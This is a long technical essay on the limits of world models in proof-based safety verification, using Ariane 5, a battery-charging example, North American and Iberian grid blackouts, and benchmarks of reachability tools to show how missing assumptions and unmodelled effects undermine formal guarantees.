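On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit had worked well on Ariane 4, and its software was practically the same on both rockets.

One part of that software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path kept the number well below that limit for as long as this part ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required for any such error. The backup unit, running identical software, had stopped about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's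 diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

The developers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that physics limited them or that the margin was large. The code contained no justification for this decision, and the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on it. The full flight simulations used software stand-ins for the units. The function that failed had no purpose after lift-off. It had stayed in the software because Ariane 4 needed it for late holds in the countdown.

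The board found that the unit's specification didn't state the restrictions that followed from its design, and it wanted a "declaration of limitation" stating them to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. It also recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption about the values the software handles and check it against the equipment's restrictions.

In the terms of assume-guarantee contracts, the unit assumed a limit on horizontal velocity that the new rocket did not guarantee. If both the assumption and the guarantee had been written down, a simple comparison before launch would have exposed the conflict. Writing down the assumption was the hard part, because the developers had never fully analysed which values the variable could take after lift-off. With a verifier that rejects any conversion without a proved bound, they would have had to do that analysis, and they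 would have needed the trajectory to prove the bound.

### What it costs to cover the domain

A designer who knows the domain can prove safety for all of it. For the air-cooled pack, the heat balance at 60 °C puts the highest provable current just below

I = √(G · (60 − T_air) / R)

The result depends heavily on how much of the domain the proof covers:

| Conditions the proof covers | Provable current |
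|---|---|
| Nominal values only (0.05 Ω, 25 W/K, 25 °C) | 132 A |
| Resistance up to 0.08 Ω, the rest nominal | 104 A |
| Cooling down to 15 W/K, the rest nominal | 102 A |
| Air up to 35 °C, the rest nominal | 111 A |
| All of these ranges together | 68 A |

Each range alone reduces the current by 15 to 23%. Together they reduce it by almost half because the factors multiply (0.79 · 0.77 · 0.85 ≈ 0.52), so charging takes nearly twice as long. Most packs on most days could safely take far more than 68 A.

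The loss grows with each company in the supply chain. Suppose a cell maker, a pack builder, a cooling supplier and a carmaker each hold back 10% of the heat they could promise to handle. The system may then use only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the heat budget, which allows 81% of the current. With ten companies, it may use only 59% of the current. Each margin is reasonable by itself, but a company that sees only its neighbour's contract can't tell how much margin the figure already includes.

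Designers can recover some of the loss by describing the domain more accurately. The 68 A limit assumes a resistance of 0.08 Ω in a pack at 60 °C. Lithium-ion cells have a lower resistance when they are warm, and the proof uses the resistance only at 60 °C. If even an aged pack has at most 0.06 Ω at that temperature, the limit rises to 79 A. If the controller also measures the air temperature, it can use a limit of 106 A when the air is at 15 °C, but the thermometer then becomes part of the trusted base.

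A probabilistic bound can also justify a higher current limit. Suppose the pack's resistance is the sum of 100 cells in series, each between 0.2 and 0.8 mΩ, with an average of at most 0.5 mΩ. The pack reaches 0.08 Ω only if every cell is at its worst. If the cells vary independently, the chance of a total above 0.066 Ω is below one in a million by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random sums. The bound needs no further knowledge of how the values are distributed. Using 0.066 Ω instead of 0.08 Ω raises the limit from 68 to 75 A.

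This gain depends on the cells varying independently, which is doubtful here. Cells in one pack share their age, heat and usually their production batch, so whatever pushes one cell to 0.8 mΩ may push all of them there. Piece-to-piece variation is a familiar problem in industry, and Lenord, Brück and Lobner, in *Towards a Credible System Simulation Architecture applicable to Heat Pump Systems*, list it among the challenges of even a seemingly simple product. To use the probabilistic limit, the pack builder would have to measure how cells vary together as well as how each one varies.

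### A thousand assumptions

Designers can't cover everything, so some conditions remain as assumptions. Suppose that the world model of a car joins 500 components with two such conditions each, and that each condition holds throughout a given year with probability 0.999. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In the other 63% of years, at least one component is outside its domain and the proof doesn't apply to the car. This is not a 63% chance of an accident, since most broken assumptions probably do no harm. But the guarantee has to allow for them. If δ is the chance that at least one assumption fails, and p is the ceiling the verifier has proved, then

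P(harm) ≤ p + δ

If p is one in a million and five assumptions each fail with probability 0.001, δ can be as high as 0.005, which is 5,000 times p. Proving such a small p therefore makes almost no difference to the total.

The sum in this example is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are related. For the thousand conditions, the union bound on δ is 1, which is no guarantee. To lower the bound to one in a million, each condition would have to fail, on average, at most once in a billion cases. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, takes about three billion trials without a failure.

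Correlation between the conditions can change the 0.37 greatly. If all thousand conditions fail only through one common cause, they all hold with probability 0.999. If no two of them ever fail in the same year, the probability that they all hold is zero. Real conditions in a car probably fail together more often than independence implies, because a single heatwave can violate dozens of them. This would make δ smaller than 0.63, but justifying a particular value requires data on joint failures.

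The same correlation weakens backups. If two sensors each fail with probability one in a thousand, the probability that both fail is one in a million if the failures are independent, but it can be as high as one in a thousand if they share a cause. Ariane 5's designers had duplicated the unit to protect against random hardware faults, which a second copy handles well. But both copies had the same validity domain, and the rocket's flight took them outside it at the same time.

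### Turning conditions into proofs and checks

Fewer assumptions remain if the verifier proves some of them. Suppose the pack's resistance comes from a table measured between 0 and 60 °C. The heat balance at 60 °C already shows that the temperature never rises above that limit. Using the model to prove that it stays valid is sound for the same reason that two contracts can soundly rely on each other. The model holds until the pack first leaves the domain, and until then the temperature can't pass 60 °C.

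The equations alone don't guarantee that the pack stays above the lower temperature limit. The current only adds heat, so a pack that starts warmer than the air can't become colder than the air, but the air itself may be below 0 °C. The designers can assume the air won't be that cold, or the charger can measure the pack's temperature and refuse to start below 0 °C.

A verifier must prove that a component stays within its model's domain, even though a modelling language may present the domain as a restriction on behaviour. If a translator treats the assertion "T is below 60" as a fact about every behaviour, it removes the behaviours that overheat, and the safety claim then holds only because they are missing. The assertion is written the same way either way, so the language's semantics must specify whether it is an assumption or a condition to prove.

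Conditions that nobody can prove need to be checked while the system runs. Zou (2026) makes this point about learned world models in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observing that operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds often remain outside the model. A self-driving car validated for certain visibility and sensor quality must keep establishing whether those conditions still hold, and what follows for safety if they don't. Engineering libraries have much the same gap when they state a model's domain of validity only in the documentation.

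ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer first published in 2014, derives a runtime monitor from a model that KeYmaera X has already verified. The model describes one cycle, in which the controller acts and the physics then runs until the next reading. The monitor uses the measured values at the start and end of each cycle to check whether the model has any run that leads from the first values to the second. In KeYmaera X's logic, this condition is a formula about the existence of a run, whereas the safety claim is about every run. The prover rewrites the formula, proving each step, until only comparisons between the two sets of measurements remain, which a small program can evaluate in every cycle. As long as these comparisons hold, the real system has done only what the safety proof covers.

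At 68 A, the current produces at most 370 W of heat in the pack, and at 50 °C the cooling path removes at least 225 W. The pack can therefore warm by no more than 0.06 degrees in 20 seconds or 0.9 degrees in five minutes. A thermometer with an error of 0.1 degrees can't detect a 0.06-degree rise, so the monitor has to compare readings five minutes apart.

Suppose a clogged filter cuts the cooling to 5 W/K while the air is at 35 °C. An aged pack then warms by 1.8 degrees in five minutes, and the monitor raises the alarm. A new pack with 0.05 Ω warms by about 0.94 degrees, slightly more than the 0.87 that the model allows. The difference is smaller than the thermometer's error, so the monitor has to pass this pack, although its temperature is heading for 81 °C. The monitor will raise the alarm once the pack is a few degrees warmer, because the model allows less warming as the pack approaches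 60 °C. Widening a model to cover more batteries also delays the detection of faults. When the car is parked and the pack is at air temperature, no heat flows, so the readings are the same whether the filter is clear or clogged.

### A safe fallback and time to reach it

Comparing readings reveals a model failure only after it has happened. ModelPlex therefore also checks each command before it takes effect, and tests whether the system would stay safe through the next cycle if reality deviated from the model by a limited amount. An alarm helps only if the system still has a safe action available and enough time to carry it out. An aged pack that loses all cooling at 68 A warms by 2.2 °C in five minutes. A monitor that compares readings five minutes apart can therefore raise the alarm too late for a pack already at 58 °C, so the charger also needs a simple cut-off that reacts within seconds.

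ARIA's original plan paired the check with the simpler backup controller. Dalrymple proposed having a fast verifier check each decision as the system runs, which can be practical where proving every case in advance would take exponential computation. The backup would perform less well than the main controller but have stronger guarantees in more situations. He also wanted the system to monitor the quantities that the safety proof relies on. The current plan keeps the monitoring, which Ammann lists under the tools for human oversight because it would alert people to anomalies. The backup controller belonged to the machine-learning work that ARIA has dropped, so teams that apply the tools will presumably have to supply their own. People may be able to respond to alerts fast enough for a warming battery, but not for a power grid that can become unstable within seconds.

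Ariane 5's software detected the failed conversion at once, but the specified response was to stop the processor. That response made sense for a random hardware fault with a healthy backup, but a stopped unit couldn't restart in flight because it couldn't easily recalculate the rocket's orientation. The inquiry board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate.

A fallback also has a validity domain, which has to include the states that trigger the alarm. For the pack, the fallback is to cut the current, which always works in the model because the current is the only source of heat. But real lithium-ion cells that get hot enough also produce heat through chemical reactions that the equation omits, and cutting the current doesn't stop those reactions.

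## Phenomena missing from the model: the record of power grid simulation

The pack's equation has no term for heat from chemical reactions, so no choice of resistance or cooling coefficient can add that heat to the model. An unmodelled phenomenon is an effect that occurs in the real system but has no term in the model. Designers can protect a proof against a wrong parameter by widening its range, as they did when they lowered the current to 68 A, but they can't do this for a missing term because it has no range.

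### Heat from a neighbouring pack

Suppose that the carmaker installs a second battery right beside the air-cooled pack, and 300 W of heat flows from it into the pack. In the worst case that the 68 A limit covers, the pack produces 370 W, the cooling path removes 15 W per degree and the air is at 35 °C, so the modelled pack settles just below 60 °C. The real pack has to shed 670 W and settles at

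35 + 670 / 15 ≈ 80 °C

The proof is still correct, and every parameter is within its range.

A designer who suspects that something is missing can add an unknown heat flow q:

C · dT/dt = I²R − G · (T − T_air) + q, with 0 ≤ q ≤ 100 W

This lowers the provable current to just under 59 A, but the proof now covers any extra source of heat up to 100 W, even one that nobody has thought of, such as sunlight on the casing or a corroded joint. It doesn't cover the neighbouring battery, whose 300 W would take the pack to 73 °C at the new limit. A bound of 300 W would have covered it and lowered the limit to 30 A, but the designer had no reason to choose 300 over 100.

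The unknown term q also covers only the variable whose equation contains it. The model has one temperature for the whole pack. If the neighbour mainly heats the nearest cells, they can pass 60 °C while the average stays below it, and q does not account for this because the model has no variable for a single cell. An over-approximation covers only effects that enter through the terms the modellers included, up to the size they chose. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every relevant effect, but no proof within the model can confirm that it does.

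Adjusting a parameter can also hide a missing term. Engineers who measure 80 °C at 68 A may conclude that the resistance is 0.145 Ω instead of 0.08 Ω, because the model then gives the measured temperature. But at 30 A the adjusted model predicts 44 °C, while the real pack reaches 60 °C. Switching off the current would also reveal the mistake, because the model predicts that the pack will cool to air temperature whatever its resistance, while the real pack stays 20 degrees warmer.

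### The western blackout of August 1996

Power grids offer the best evidence on terms missing from models. Engineers combine many companies' models of thousands of generators, lines and controllers into one model of a grid, and instruments record what the grid actually does. ARIA also wants to apply its tools to grids. Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid, where people may be unable to write out a proof of stability and AI systems would have to train a certificate instead.

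On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt of the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, reconstructed the event in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999). A 500 kV line sagged too close to a tree and went out of service, which shifted its 1,300 MW to other lines. About five minutes later two smaller lines failed, and 13 generators at the McNary power station began to shut down one after another because their protection malfunctioned.

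Distant generators on a grid behave somewhat like weights joined by springs, so a shock sets them swinging against each other. The swings normally die out, but this time they continued at nearly constant size for up to 40 seconds and then grew. The lines between Oregon and California disconnected 75 seconds after the first McNary generator shut down.

Kosterev and colleagues then simulated the same sequence with the region's standard model, which combined data from the individual utilities. In the simulation the swings died out, the voltage didn't decay, and the dip in frequency was only 60% as deep as the recorded one. They had to make five changes before the simulation resembled the recordings:

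| Part of the grid | Standard model | Real grid |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current link to California | Two ends, constant power | Four converter stations, some of which reached their limits and joined the swings |
| Automatic generation control | Absent | Raised output at three dams and loaded the weakened lines further |
| Large steam turbines | Raise their power as soon as frequency falls | Can take minutes to respond |
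| Voltage controls on the lower Columbia river | Absent | Limited the plants' support for the voltage |
| Customers' loads in the north-west | Draw a constant current | Included many motors, for air conditioning and irrigation |

Most of these were missing terms. The model of the link had no mechanism for switching control modes, so no parameter value could have made it switch. Dynamic simulations usually left out automatic generation control, probably because it acts over tens of seconds and most studies concerned the first few seconds. The steam turbine error was different because the model included a response that many real turbines didn't give. A parameter range that included "no response" would have covered it.

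Kosterev and colleagues changed the loads last, because the simulated swings still had too much damping after the other four changes. In the final seconds before the break-up, each recorded swing was about 1.6 times the size of the one before, compared with about 1.5 times in the repaired simulation. This is a close match, but they used the same event to repair the model and to judge the repair. They did compare several features, including the timing of the swings in different regions, which makes a lucky match less likely. The load model still resembles the 0.145 Ω resistance, because they adjusted it until the curves agreed. Slides from the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative, a group that promotes precisely timed grid measurements, state that load models can reproduce past events but predict future ones "only in principle, and not in detail" (NASPI, 2013).

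A verifier using the standard model could have certified that the grid would withstand this disturbance. The certificate would probably have been easy to find, since the modelled swings died out quickly, and a perfect checker would have accepted it.

The Bonneville agency used the repaired model to plan reinforcements, including better controls for the direct-current link. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the body that coordinates the western grid also began to require baseline performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results in its models.

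### Solar plants that misread the grid

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire in southern California reached a corridor with four high-voltage lines and caused faults on them. Solar plants then cut their output by 1,178 MW (pv magazine, *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed*, 2022), although the fire had damaged none of their panels. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, analysed the event in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

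The cause was the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current in step with the grid. Some wrongly calculated that the frequency had fallen from its normal 60 Hz to below 57 Hz, and shut down as their settings required. They measured frequency almost instantaneously, so a fault's brief distortion of the voltage wave produced a false reading. National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages* describes this misreading as the main contributor. Other inverters stopped because they were set to do so whenever the voltage left the range of 0.9 to 1.1 times its normal value, according to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*.

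Programs that simulate whole grids usually describe voltage as a smooth wave whose size and timing change slowly. Such a model leaves out distortions that last a fraction of a cycle, so its inverters can't misread them. The simulated solar plants may therefore keep running even if the simulated fault matches the real one in every other respect. Three years earlier, NASPI's slides had raised a related problem, that the response of modern loads can depend on the exact point in the wave at which a fault strikes.

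NERC's task force recommended that inverters wait before shutting down over frequency. It also recommended that inverters that pause because of abnormal voltage begin restoring their output within five seconds (Troutman Energy Report, 2017). The delay worked. When another fire, Canyon 2, caused line faults in October 2017, NERC found no inverter that had shut down over a false frequency reading. Most of the inverters that shut down did so because of voltage spikes shorter than one cycle. Adding the frequency error to the model after Blue Cut would therefore not have been enough to predict the next event correctly.

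NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) describes similar events that followed in California. Then on 9 May 2021 a fault near Odessa, Texas, caused the state's grid to lose more than 1,100 MW of solar power at plants up to 200 miles away. NERC (2021) described the fault as "normally cleared", meaning that the grid's protection had removed it as designed. Any ordinary planning study would have included such a fault. This was the first widespread loss of solar output in Texas, although NERC had been reporting on such losses in California for four years. A second disturbance near Odessa followed in June 2022. Daily Energy Insider's *Report by NERC and WECC says reduction of solar resources could cause* states that four more events in California in 2021 led NERC to repeat its Odessa recommendations.

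In August 2023, after another loss of solar output, NERC's *2023 Southwest Utah Solar Loss Disturbance Report* (2023) still described "widespread abnormal performance" of such plants. NERC had by then analysed at least ten such events in seven years. In May 2025 it issued its highest level of alert on the plants' performance and how their owners model them. This is a poor record for an industry that knew from the first event where to look. The number of companies involved is probably the reason, since a lesson that one owner learns in California doesn't change another owner's settings or model files in Texas.

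### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to conduct the official investigation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout the first in Europe driven by excessive voltage.

The mechanism involves reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and other equipment without doing any net work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply a lot of it, so on a sunny spring day the operator needs plants that absorb it. Large renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they delivered, whatever the voltage was. When they delivered less, they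 absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators in Spain and France dealt with two episodes of power swings like those of 1996. They cut exports, reconnected lines and changed the control of a direct-current link. This stopped the swings but raised the voltage, because reconnected lines supply reactive power and lightly loaded lines consume less of it. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes the blackout directly to "overlooked interactions" between swings and voltage stability, each of which engineers understood well by itself.

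From 12:32 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that, at a typical ratio of reactive to active power, this removed about 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected plants that had been delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar. The voltage on the 400 kV grid there was 417.9 kV, within the normal European limit of 420 kV. But the overvoltage relays that disconnect plants to protect equipment are often on the plants' side of a transformer, where the voltage can be too high even when the transmission line is within its limit. Another 727 MW of generation disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more within the next two seconds. Each loss removed absorption and raised the voltage at the remaining plants.

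An invented example shows how much a model without relays can miss. Suppose that every 100 Mvar of lost absorption raises the voltage by 2 kV. Four plants absorb 150 Mvar each, and their relays disconnect them at 420, 422, 424 and 426 kV. The voltage is 418 kV when a fifth plant stops absorbing 165 Mvar, which raises it to 421.3 kV. In a model without relays, the voltage stays there. With relays, the first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 424.3 kV. The next two plants then disconnect, which raises it to 430.3 kV, and the last plant's disconnection raises it to 433.3 kV.

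Adding an unknown disturbance of up to 5 kV to the model without relays, as q was added to the battery, wouldn't have covered this. The missing effect is a feedback, so its size depends on the state of the grid and on how many plants are close to their limits. A designer who bases a fixed bound on ordinary days will make it too small.

### What the Spanish operator had assumed

Unlike for 1996, the public record doesn't contain a failed simulation to compare with the event. But Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, explains in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that it made its daily planning calculations "always assuming" that generators met their legal obligations, which included absorbing reactive power on request.

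The panel found that several large conventional generators had met the required value less than 75% of the time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that some renewable plants had relays set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that some of these relays acted without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and neither the transmission operator nor most local network companies could observe them.

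In the language of assume-guarantee contracts, the operator relied on guarantees that some components didn't meet. The contracts also left too little margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV in some conditions, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A verifier would have approved these limits, with a margin of 0 or 5 kV. But it would have compared voltages at the connection to the grid, while the relays responded to voltages elsewhere.

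The parties disagree about whose failure this was. In March 2026 Red Eléctrica (2026) read the final report as proof that it had not failed and blamed the generators. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), sponsored by the large generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa, stresses long-standing weaknesses in voltage control. It notes that operators switched equipment manually more than a hundred times that morning and that the plan for the day included fewer voltage-controlling units than any other in 2025. Both accounts come from parties with money at stake, and ENTSO-E's panel declined to assign liability. The accounts are compatible for modelling purposes, because earlier disconnections from overvoltage were already evidence that the planning assumptions were wrong, whoever should have acted on it.

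T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel couldn't establish the cause of most of the disconnections in the first seconds, though it found that at least ten broke the requirements. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more spinning mass in the generators would not have.

The emergency system worked as designed but didn't help. Its designers assumed that a failing grid has too little generation, so the system disconnects customers when the frequency falls. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so the response may have made the problem worse. As with the battery's fallback, the response was safe in the designers' model.

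The panel recommended that renewable plants respond to voltage wherever possible, that operators automate the switching of the coils that absorb reactive power, and that Spain keep to the 420 kV limit. It also recommended that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation and save a copy of the grid model immediately after any major event. These recommendations are voluntary.

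### How engineers find what is missing

Engineers find most missing effects by replaying recorded disturbances. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes the procedure. Engineers pick a disturbance, set the model to the conditions just before it, run the simulation and compare the result with the recordings. They don't need a blackout, because small disturbances occur all the time, but a small one may not trigger the effect that matters. The direct-current link joined the swings of 1996 only after the voltage had fallen so far that its converters reached their limits, and any milder event would have confirmed the simple model.

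Unlike a simulation, a staged test of real equipment can reveal effects that nobody thought of, but only if the test includes their causes. Testing a pack on a bench won't reveal the heat it gets from its neighbour, whereas ten minutes of thermometer readings in a parked car with the neighbour running might. The power plant tests done after 1996 improve the model of each plant, but they can't show how a direct-current link, a dam's controls and a million air conditioners affect each other.

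Models also become wrong over time as owners replace equipment and customers buy new appliances. Allen and Kosterev warn that models "drift" from the real system, and that discrepancies that look insignificant in single components add up. The five-year updates address this, but the addition of many solar plants can change a region's grid considerably in less than five years.

Safety margins protect against effects that nobody has found. Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, under which the grid must survive the loss of any single large component. It applies whatever caused the failure, so it covers causes that no model contains, from a falling tree to a software error. It doesn't cover a single cause that disables many components. A line fault that also shuts down dozens of solar plants is one event in the real grid but many in the operator's list. Red Eléctrica argued that the events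 of April 2025 went far beyond the criterion. This is true, but it also shows how much the criterion depends on failures being separate. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a milder case. A broken wire took out a 400 kV line, which the criterion covers, but minutes later a power source unexpectedly cut its output and other lines became overloaded.

### What a proof-based scheme could keep

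Replaying recordings is a good way to test world models used in proofs, and the test is stricter than it is for ordinary simulations. An engineer comparing a simulated curve with a recorded one has to judge whether they are close enough. If a world model gives a set of possible histories, the recorded history is either in the set, allowing for measurement error, or outside it. A single recording outside the set refutes the model, and every proof that relies on the model loses its support. If the model gives probabilities instead, the test needs more data, because an unlikely history can still occur. The test is weak when a model allows a very wide range of histories, as the clogged filter showed. A refutation also doesn't identify the missing term.

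A repaired model also needs new proofs. Each of the five changes in 1996 affected how the whole grid swings, so each would have invalidated a proof of the grid's stability. Automation would help more here than in ordinary simulation. If AI systems can find certificates with little effort, revising a model every month becomes practical. Certificates could carry an expiry date, after which the gatekeeper blocks the system until someone has compared the model with recent recordings. A repair fitted to one event should count as unconfirmed until it has predicted another.

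A world model can directly include safety margins that ignore the cause of a failure. The modeller lets any one component do anything at any moment, and the verifier has to prove safety regardless. Allowing any two components to fail is safer but reduces performance more, and allowing every solar plant near a fault to stop would require a very large reserve. Somebody still has to decide which components might fail together, and the record of the solar plants suggests that this is the decision people get wrong.

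Albustami and Taha's method comes close to being a checker for the Iberian mechanism. For each possible event, it computes the voltage at every overvoltage relay and checks whether the fast controls can respond before the relay acts. Where the data on a plant are too poor, it draws no conclusion about safety, which is how a verifier should treat a known gap. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid, no plant that it classified as safe disconnected in the period the method covers. But they built the method after the blackout had revealed the mechanism, and it does not cover overloaded lines, which were the problem in the Czech grid ten weeks after the Iberian collapse.

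Such a scheme can't copy the grid engineers' access to failures. They corrected the western model because their instruments had recorded the western grid collapsing. Grid collapses have done serious but temporary harm. Spain and Portugal, for example, had their power back within a day. If an AI system's first serious failure is irreversible, there will be no chance to correct the model afterwards. Recordings of the past may also be less informative for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and matching every earlier recording doesn't test whether a model is accurate in those.

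The Blue Cut fire suggests a less harmful way to learn, because the grid survived it and the investigation still exposed a flaw that affected solar plants across the region. A developer could likewise first let an AI system act only where a failure does little damage, and investigate every surprise as thoroughly as a disaster. This would find effects that appear in every car, like the heat from a neighbouring battery, but fewer of the effects that depend on scale. One solar plant that stops for a few minutes looks like a minor fault, and a trial with ten such plants would probably not have alarmed anyone.

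## Size: what can be simulated, what can be proved, and who writes the models

A cascade of disconnecting plants appears only in a model that contains many plants, so a world model for a power grid has to be large. Engineers already simulate grids with half a million variables. Tools that prove safety can handle models anywhere near that size only if the models are linear, meaning that their rates of change are weighted sums of their variables and inputs, which isn't true of power grids or neural networks.

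### The largest simulations

Translating a large Modelica model can take much longer than simulating it. In *ScalableTestGrids* (2021), Casella and Guironnet ran OpenModelica on artificial power grids of increasing size. The largest grid that fit in the workstation's memory had 397,788 equations for about 4,000 generators, lines, transformers and loads. Simulating it took 35 seconds, but generating and compiling the code took 15 minutes.

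The delay arises because flattening writes out every component. Scuttari (2025, *MARCO*) gives the example of a three-line loop that stands for 100 capacitor equations. Tools typically unroll the loop and generate code for each equation. MARCO, an experimental compiler from the Politecnico di Milano, keeps the loop intact. Agosta, Casella and colleagues (2023, *MARCO*) used it on a model of a heat exchanger network with 14.8 million equations. The model compiled in 10 seconds and ran in 9.3 hours. A thermal model of a computer chip with 4.5 million equations ran in 10 minutes. OpenModelica's developers have since added a similar method, and ITEA, a European research programme, reports that it works on models with millions of equations.

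These records depend on repetition, since both large MARCO models consist of one part copied many times in a regular pattern. At that time, the compiler also couldn't handle events such as a fan switching on. Casella and Guironnet listed every line and generator separately because real grids have no such pattern.

Specialised grid programs avoid the translation step. *A Study of Fixed versus Adaptive Step Sizes for Phasor Dynamics Simulations* (Roberts, Birchfield and colleagues, 2026) simulated a synthetic grid covering the eastern United States, with 70,000 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet) and about 548,000 variables. Computing ten seconds of grid behaviour around a short fault took 155 seconds with an adaptive time step and 347 seconds with the customary fixed step. The overall error was about 3.5% in both cases.

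Grid operators need many such runs. Casella and Guironnet report that the French control centre simulated 1,270 scenarios every half hour to check that generators would stay in step after a disturbance. That is enough for a long list of single failures. But the French extra-high-voltage grid has about 4,300 generators, lines and transformers, so simulating the loss of every pair would take 9.3 million runs, or five months at that rate.

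More detailed physics limits engineers to simulating smaller systems. The brief distortions that shut down solar plants after the Blue Cut fire appear only in a simulation that follows the full voltage wave. *A Nested Heterogeneous Multiscale Framework for Power System Dynamic Simulation* (2026) describes such a simulation for a grid of 390 buses with 4,435 states (variables whose values the model carries forward in time). A conventional solver taking steps of 10 microseconds needed about four and a half minutes to simulate 50 seconds of grid behaviour. A new method that skips ahead when little is happening was 11 times faster.

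### The largest proofs

Developers of verification tools compare their tools every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. Most of the tools compute a reachable set, which contains every state the model can reach from the permitted starting states. If the set contains no unsafe state, the model is safe for the period covered.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the contest results for linear systems. The largest problem models heat spreading through a block divided into small cubes, with one state, the temperature, for each cube. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified the version with 125,000 states in 20 minutes. Neither of the two competing tools solved the version with a million states, whose full table of coefficients would fill eight terabytes.

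The simulated chip has about 250,000 states, so for heat flow, simulation and proof are surprisingly close in size. But the proof covers very little uncertainty. The only unknown is the starting temperature of one heated corner, which is between 0.9 and 1.1. Because the model is linear, the temperature at the centre of the block is proportional to that starting temperature, so one accurate simulation at 1.1 would find the worst case. The verifier adds a bound on the numerical error and covers the moments between time steps.

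The competition's random problems are a better test, and Althoff and colleagues consider them the best guide to how the tools perform in practice. A program generates them on the competition server, so the developers can't tune their tools to them in advance. Each has a range of starting states and five inputs that can change at any moment. CORA verified a system with 5,000 state variables in 27 seconds, while the other tool, JuliaReach, solved none with 500 or more.

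Analysis can take much longer when inputs are free to change. On a model of a vibrating beam with 2,000 states, JuliaReach took 3.7 seconds when the load was unknown but constant, and 869 seconds when it could vary. But the algorithms are improving quickly. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) reports verifying a 578-state model in under 3 seconds, 47 and 267 times faster than two earlier algorithms. Its method takes small time steps only where the safety claim is at risk.

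Model sizes fall sharply once a model switches between modes or contains nonlinear equations. The competition's powertrain problem, which is linear apart from its switching, has at most 51 continuous variables. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) lists six tools and seven problems in the nonlinear category, and two of the problems involve some switching. *Verse* (2026) compares a newer tool with CORA and JuliaReach on six of the competition's standard problems and reports that the new tool solved all six. The nonlinear problems among them include the Laub–Loomis model, which has seven equations for a network of enzymes, and a model of a spacecraft approaching a target, with two positions and two velocities.

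Systems with neural controllers are about as small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in which one car follows another. It has six states (the position, speed and acceleration of each car), and a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration. The tools must show that if the car in front brakes, the other keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. One of the four tools treats the controller as if it responded continuously, although it acts only every tenth of a second. As with the battery whose software reads the temperature every 20 seconds, a proof about the continuous version doesn't show that the real one is safe.

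| Model | States | What one result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, simulated | about 250,000 | One run |
| Grid with smooth waves, simulated | 138,228 | One fault, for 10 s |
| Grid with full waveform, simulated | 4,435 | One fault, for 50 s |
| Heat in a block, linear proof | 125,000 | One uncertain starting temperature |
| Random systems, linear proof | 5,000 | A range of starting states and five varying inputs |
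| Enzyme network, nonlinear proof | 7 | A small range of starting states |
| Car following another, neural controller | 6 | A range of starting states, for 5 s |

### One path and 10²⁰ states

Suppose ten battery modules sit side by side, and a verifier divides each module's temperature range into 100 cells. A joint state specifies a cell for every module, so there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. This growth in the number of joint states as modules are added is called state explosion. A simulation of the same ten modules updates only ten numbers at each step, because it follows a single path.

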